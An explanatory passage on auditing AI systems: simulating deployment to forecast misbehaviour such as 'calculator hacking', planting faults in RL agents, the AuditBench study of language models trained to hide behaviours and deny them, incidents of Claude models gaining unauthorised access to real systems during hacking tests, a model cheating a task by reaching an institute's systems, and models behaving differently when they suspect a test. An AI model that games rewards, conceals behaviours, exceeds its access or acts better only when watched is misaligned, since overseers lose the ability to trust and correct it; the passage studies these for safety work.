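In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) compared forecasts of a model's misbehaviour with what happened after its release. To make the forecasts, they took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. An automated grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

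The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time when a misbehaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the categories where a comparison was possible, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. But for GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as in the previous model.

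The largest error involved "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo conversations from its own deployment, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment, such as tools that behaved differently. Differences in the environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

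The simulation can also miss rare misbehaviours. Williams and colleagues put the threshold for noticing a new one at about 0.003%, which is also the 3/n limit for 100,000 clean conversations. A misbehaviour just below that threshold would still occur about 30,000 times in a billion replies.

### Planting faults in trained policies

A tester can measure how well an audit finds faults by planting known ones and counting how many it catches. Software engineers call this mutation testing, and they call the altered programs mutants. In *µPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) built a mutation testing tool for reinforcement learning. They collected real mistakes from developers' posts and code repositories, then derived 15 ways to introduce similar ones. The tool implements eight of these, such as training for too few episodes or giving too little weight to future rewards.

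Retraining the same agent can give a different policy, so comparing a single pair of agents would be unreliable. Thomas and colleagues trained ten normal agents and ten mutants for each fault setting, pairing agents trained on the same starting situations. The tests detect, or "kill", a mutant if it fails significantly more often than its normal partner. Thomas and colleagues excluded mutants that could not be distinguished from the normal agent even in the training situations, and ones so bad that almost any test would detect them.

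They then compared a weak and a strong set of tests. The weak set was the 50 easiest of 200 random situations, and the strong set was 100 situations that a failure predictor had rated as dangerous. The table shows the average share of mutants each set detected, with the training algorithm in brackets.

| Task | Weak tests | Strong tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole (DQN) | 66% | 71% |
| Cart-Pole (PPO) | 45% | 55% |
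| Lunar lander (DQN) | 31% | 77% |
| Lunar lander (PPO) | 8% | 73% |
| Parking a car (SAC) | 20% | 95% |
| Parking a car (TQC) | 3% | 53% |
| Humanoid (SAC) | 0% | 17% |
| Humanoid (TQC) | 5% | 10% |

In parking and the lunar lander, the strong tests caught clearly more of the planted faults than the weak ones did, though this may be partly because there were twice as many strong tests. In the humanoid task, even the strong tests missed at least 83% of the planted faults. If a humanoid agent passed these tests, a tester would still have little reason to be confident that it had no faults.

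Detection rates also help estimate how many faults remain. If an audit detects 30% of planted faults and finds three real ones, there are probably about ten real faults in total, assuming they are as easy to find as the planted ones. They may not be. The faults in µPRL are training mistakes, which often make an agent worse in many situations. KataGo was superhuman overall, and its weakness to the cyclic strategy appeared only in unusual positions. A high mutation score would therefore be weak evidence that the same tests could find a weakness like KataGo's.

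### Planting hidden behaviours in language models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in language models, including flattery, a secret loyalty to one country's interests and faking solutions to impossible coding problems. They trained the models to deny these behaviours when asked. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the denial, which gave 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B.

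An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if another model judged that any guess was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions had one extra tool:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri's default audits | 30.9% |
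| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Writing the opening words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |

The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts for the tool. Without this helper, the last three tools gave success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than chat alone. The investigator often failed to use the tools well, and it never tried plain text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

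Other tools produced useful evidence, but the investigator misread it or got distracted by it. Petri's summaries described one model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the investigator concluded that the model was sycophantic. Investigators that read Petri's summaries also questioned the model only about a third as often as those with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what the investigator concludes the tool-to-agent gap. A tester therefore needs to measure the whole audit, since a good result for the tool alone may not carry over to the audit.

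Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues note that naturally arising flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

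At these rates, a clean result may prove little. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour, and an audit detects 35.5% of those 100 with no false alarms. It passes about 65 flawed models and all 900 good ones, so a model that passes still has a 6.7% chance of being flawed, down from 10% before the audit. In a real audit, the investigator would also have to work out which of its ten guesses was right. The detection rate for planted faults should be measured with the same auditor and materials as the real audit, because scores can depend heavily on what the auditor has read.

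### Failures nobody was looking for

An audit can also record a failure that nobody notices. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests of hacking ability in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents in which the models had gained unauthorised access to real systems.

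That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission while gathering files for an outside evaluator and then found a fourth incident from seven months earlier. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no other cases as serious. The tests were meant to measure skill, so Anthropic could not have learned from the scores alone that the models had broken into the wrong systems.

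UK AISI describes another hacking test in which a configuration error made the task impossible. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach the institute's own systems, and the attempt set off a security alert. UK AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower limits because its monitor may miss some attempts.

An audit with a high coverage score can still miss failures, because the score measures only the features that the tester chose to count. In a simulator with ten settings, each divided into ten ranges, ten tests can cover every range of every setting. But there are ten billion combinations, and a million tests would reach at most 0.01% of them. Using coverage to guide the search may not help either, since the replication of MDPFuzz found at least as many failures without MDPFuzz's novelty guidance.

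### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's analysis of the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2. The analysis linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

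A model's suspicion that it is being tested could greatly weaken a clean result. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it does not suspect a test, and it suspects one in 90% of test runs. Then only about 100 of 1,000 clean runs are informative, and the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour when it does not suspect a test is 3% rather than 0.3%. More realistic tests can reduce the problem. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, which used real conversations, models showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as in actual use.

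### Proving that a failure cannot happen

Formal verification can rule out a failure for a stated property and a stated model of the task. For the truck on the line that ends at position 10, the earlier braking formula gives the point where full braking would stop it. Suppose the policy accelerates only if that would keep the stopping point at or below 10, and otherwise brakes. The stopping point starts at 0, accelerating never takes it past 10, and braking leaves it unchanged. The truck is never beyond its stopping point, so it never passes 10 in any run.

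The proof assumes that the brakes work. If they fail once at (6, 3), the truck moves to (9, 3) and its stopping point becomes 12.

For a neural network, a program has to check every state the policy might reach. Mazouni and colleagues review several ways to do this. One replaces the task with a simpler model that allows everything the real task allows, and possibly more, so a policy that never fails in the model never fails in the real task. This requires the network's weights, a formal description of the task and suitable conditions for grouping the task's states. Another method divides the possible inputs into small regions and calculates what the network could output for each. It needs no model of the task, but can check only rules about single decisions.

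How large a policy a verifier can handle depends on the network, the property, the number of steps and the task. Even on the planning tasks that Cascioli and colleagues used, their verifier often ran out of time or memory. A language-model agent is far harder to verify, because it may have hundreds of billions of parameters and deal with people and websites that nobody can describe formally.

Verifying a small program that restricts the agent is more realistic than verifying the agent itself. If every refund has to pass through a program that rejects amounts above $100, a verifier can prove that the program enforces this limit without analysing the language model. The proof would rule out a single refund of $500, but not five refunds of $100 to the wrong customer.
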